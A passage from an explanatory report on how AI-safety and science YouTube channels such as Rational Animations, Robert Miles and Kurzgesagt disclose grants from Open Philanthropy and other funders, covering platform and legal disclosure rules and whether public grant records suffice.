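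| Rational Animations, during the 2024 grant | Goal misgeneralisation, January 2025 | Narration | None in the script | None | None |
| Rational Animations, during the 2024 grant | ControlAI video, May 2025 | Narration | ControlAI | "their support" | None |
| Miles, after the first two grants | Clearer Thinking, 2021 | Podcast | LTFF | Credited with letting him aim for quality | Not established |
| Miles, all periods from 2019 to 2024 | His own videos | Narration, screen and descriptions | Not established | Not established | Not established |

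These gaps don't show that any channel failed to disclose a grant, because a notice could be elsewhere in the video or its description. Each channel's website and Patreon page might also name its funders. Watching the videos to the end and reading the full descriptions could settle most of these cases.

Both channels have been fairly open on forums about their funding. Writer discussed his FTX application in public comments, and both channels gave Austin and Abramovitch their funding totals. But while people who read a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety channels already know that funders support such videos, a student who finds a video through YouTube's recommendations may not know this.

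### How Kurzgesagt named Open Philanthropy

Kurzgesagt, the large animation channel that Open Philanthropy paid under contract, named its funder more clearly in at least one video. On 28 June 2022, six months after its first known contract, it released *The Last Human*, about how many people might live in the future. According to the description, reproduced in Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* (2022), the video was created "in partnership with the Open Philanthropy Project", the funder's older name. The video had about 12.3 million views when the description was copied.

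Kurzgesagt was more direct on its own website, where *The Last Human on Earth* says the video "was sponsored by Open Philanthropy" because the two organisations shared an interest in the far future. "Sponsored" makes clear that Open Philanthropy paid, whereas a partnership might involve only research or publicity. Neither page gives an amount.

The video itself apparently included a credit too, so viewers could learn about the support without opening the description. One viewer wrote in *Kurzgesagt The Last Human Youtube* that support from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University, "became apparent from the video itself". The viewer didn't give the credit's wording or say when it appeared.

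The same description credits Kurzgesagt's patrons, "who support us every month and made this video possible". Both credits could be true, since a video can have several funders, but viewers couldn't tell who had paid for most of it.

An early copy of the description began with a link to an 80,000 Hours page for viewers who wanted to learn about longtermism. Kurzgesagt credited Open Philanthropy lower down but didn't mention that Open Philanthropy also supported 80,000 Hours. The later copy has the credit but not the link.

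In a comment under the video, Kurzgesagt announced new channels in six languages, said that translation took a lot of time and money, and asked viewers to spread the word. The comment didn't mention Open Philanthropy, even though translation was one of the stated uses of the 2021 contract. Kurzgesagt confirmed publicly in January 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was helping to pay for translations and TikTok videos.

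There is no public list of the videos and clips Kurzgesagt made under its three contracts, so nobody outside the two organisations can work out how many carried a credit. Kurzgesagt's page for potential sponsors, *Let's create together!*, also lists Open Philanthropy among past partners, but doesn't match each partner to a video.

Kurzgesagt's best-known video about AI risk, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), had a commercial sponsor. The video's description thanks Brilliant, which sells online courses, and offers viewers a free trial and a discount. Viewers can easily recognise this as advertising. Open Philanthropy had no comparable product to sell, so a credit to it needs more explanation.

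### "Bought off by billionaires"

In December 2022, a YouTuber called The Hated One accused Kurzgesagt of being "basically bought off by billionaires" and of producing propaganda for its sponsors. He estimated that the channel had received $7 million from billionaires' foundations and $3.5 million from patrons over its history.

His estimate for the foundations was only somewhat high. By then, Open Philanthropy had published two contracts worth about $5.6 million, and the Gates Foundation had given Kurzgesagt $570,000 in 2015, for a total of about $6.2 million. But comparing that total with Patreon alone leaves out Kurzgesagt's other income from viewers, especially shop sales.

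Kurzgesagt replied in a written statement on 23 January 2023. It said that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers through its shop, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24% from grants and sponsorship, including commercial sponsorship. It also said that every deal it had signed ruled out editorial influence by sponsors or donors. The Hated One published a response to the statement.

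Two months later, on 28 March 2023, Kurzgesagt released *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, a 10-minute video that presented its finances to the audience of its science videos. The figures cover the previous eight years.

| Source | Share of Kurzgesagt's income |
|---|---|
| Shop | 40% |
| YouTube advertising | 13% |
| Patreon | 9% |
| Open Philanthropy | 5% |
| Gates organisations | About 3% |
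| Other institutional sponsors, such as the Red Cross and the UN | 2% |

Kurzgesagt's summary *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs* gives these shares but doesn't break down the remaining 28%. Much of it presumably comes from commercial sponsorship and client work.

On these figures, patrons had paid slightly more than Open Philanthropy and the Gates organisations together. The Hated One thought patrons had paid half as much as those funders, but he had to guess the patrons' total. He also seems to have counted the full value of the contracts, while Kurzgesagt may have counted only the money it had received, with part of the first two-year contract still unpaid.

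The eight-year average understates how large a funder Open Philanthropy was at the time. Its first known contract dates from December 2021, so nearly all its payments must have come in the last year or so of the period. If Kurzgesagt had earned the same amount every year, 5% of eight years' income would be 40% of one year's. The real share was probably lower because the channel had grown, but viewers couldn't work it out from the video.

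Kurzgesagt also said that its funders could suggest a broad area, such as global health or climate change, but that its contracts barred them from influencing a video's details or conclusions. Kurzgesagt had often suggested the topics for the Gates-funded videos itself. Neither Kurzgesagt nor Open Philanthropy has published the contracts, so outsiders can't check these terms.

Some critics thought Kurzgesagt and its donors shared a preference for solving problems through markets and new technology, though they didn't think Bill Gates or anyone else was dictating scripts. A contract that protects editorial independence doesn't address this complaint, because a donor can choose a channel that already shares its views. Acknowledging the funding at least lets viewers take the relationship into account.

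### What YouTube and the law require

YouTube requires creators to declare paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements. The creator ticks a box when uploading a video, and YouTube shows viewers a short label at the start saying the video includes paid promotion. The label doesn't name the payer or replace any notice the law requires.

YouTube's broad definition of sponsorship covers videos that a third party has financed in whole or in part, and adds that these videos generally promote the third party's brand, message or product. A grant for animation costs fits the first part. Whether it fits the second is less clear, because a funder that wants people to take AI risk seriously might count that as its message. But a "paid promotion" label could mislead viewers if the funder never asked the channel to promote anything.

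The ControlAI video is a clearer case, since it promotes ControlAI by name and asks viewers to join. If ControlAI gave the studio money or anything else of value to make the video, the studio should have ticked the box. It is unclear whether the video carried the label.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in commerce. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how it applies that power to people who recommend things. Speakers should disclose any connection to the advertiser that viewers wouldn't expect and that might change how much they trust the recommendation. The disclosure has to be hard to miss. When the recommendation is in a video, the FTC wants the disclosure in the video itself and doesn't consider one in the description enough.

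The guides apply to advertising or promotional messages about a product, a term that includes services, brands and companies. A video explaining why an AI agent ignored a coin doesn't recommend a product, so the guides normally wouldn't cover a grant for its animation. They are more likely to cover a video urging viewers to support its funder, but the FTC would have to treat a request to join a political campaign as commercial, and it has limited authority over nonprofits.

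The United Kingdom has two relevant sets of rules. One is an industry code, enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority, under which people must be able to recognise advertising as advertising. For videos and posts made with a brand, the Authority looks at whether the brand paid and whether it had some control over the content. Payment can include free products or other benefits, and control can include a right to approve the script. The code also covers advertising for causes, though mainly when somebody has paid for the space or is asking for donations.

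Consumer law may still apply if the funder pays but has no control. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, bans editorial content that promotes a product when a business has paid for the promotion and nobody makes that clear. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the ban, which, like the American guides, is aimed at businesses that promote products to consumers.

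A grant therefore ordinarily falls outside the main American and British rules if there is no product to promote and the funder has no right to approve the script. Open Philanthropy's notices for Rational Animations describe grants of this kind, although they don't set out all the terms. Kurzgesagt's contracts, as it describes them, would also fall outside the British test for control. The ControlAI video is harder to classify, because ControlAI's leader helped write the script and the video asks viewers to support the organisation. If ControlAI also paid, a British regulator would have reason to look at the video.

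### Would a public grant record be enough?

Grant records can include more detail than fits in a video. Open Philanthropy stated the amount and purpose of its 2023 grant to Rational Animations in one sentence, and linked the grant to the earlier support. Reading this out in every video would annoy viewers, who would soon stop listening. A prominent credit could also falsely suggest that the funder had checked the script or agreed with all of it.

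It isn't always obvious which videos should carry a notice, either. The LTFF paid mainly for Miles's time, so its money may have helped with a video he researched during a grant and released after it ended. Patrons also supported him. A general statement on the channel page might describe that arrangement more accurately than a credit on each video.

Viewers can only check a grant record if they know which funder to look up. They also need to know that Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. The LTFF's page now carries a notice that the fund has closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs readers to a separate legacy page. Even viewers who find the right fund may not find every grant, because the LTFF let recipients opt out of public reports.

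Published amounts can also conflict. Open Philanthropy's figure in euros for the 2024 grant to Rational Animations is twice Good Ventures' figure.

The records for Kurzgesagt exist only because Open Philanthropy made an exception to its usual practice for contracts. The Hated One used Open Philanthropy's pages on Kurzgesagt as sources for his criticism. Without those pages, viewers would have depended on Kurzgesagt to disclose the support, and critics would have found it harder to estimate how large the support was.

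When a grant pays specifically for videos, there is therefore a stronger case for putting a notice in each one than for relying on records. A short on-screen credit could name the funder, and the description could link to the record for the amount and period. If the funder had no say over the script, the notice could state that too, so that viewers don't assume the funder approved the video. For a personal stipend like Miles's, one line in the description of each video released during the grant would be a reasonable compromise.

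Disclosing a partnership doesn't remove every concern about the partner. The commenter who objected to the ending of the ControlAI video knew about the partnership, but he worried that viewers would go on to see other ControlAI campaigns that weren't open about their aims. He preferred a general rule against promoting particular organisations, like the policy that keeps advertisements for individual organisations off the front page of the forum LessWrong. He admitted that the forum had made an exception for its own fundraising.

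Channels can still improve the funding notices on their old videos by adding a line to the description, which takes a few minutes and is easier than changing the narration. Rational Animations' videos keep attracting viewers long after a grant has ended, so the added line would reach people who never saw the original announcement.
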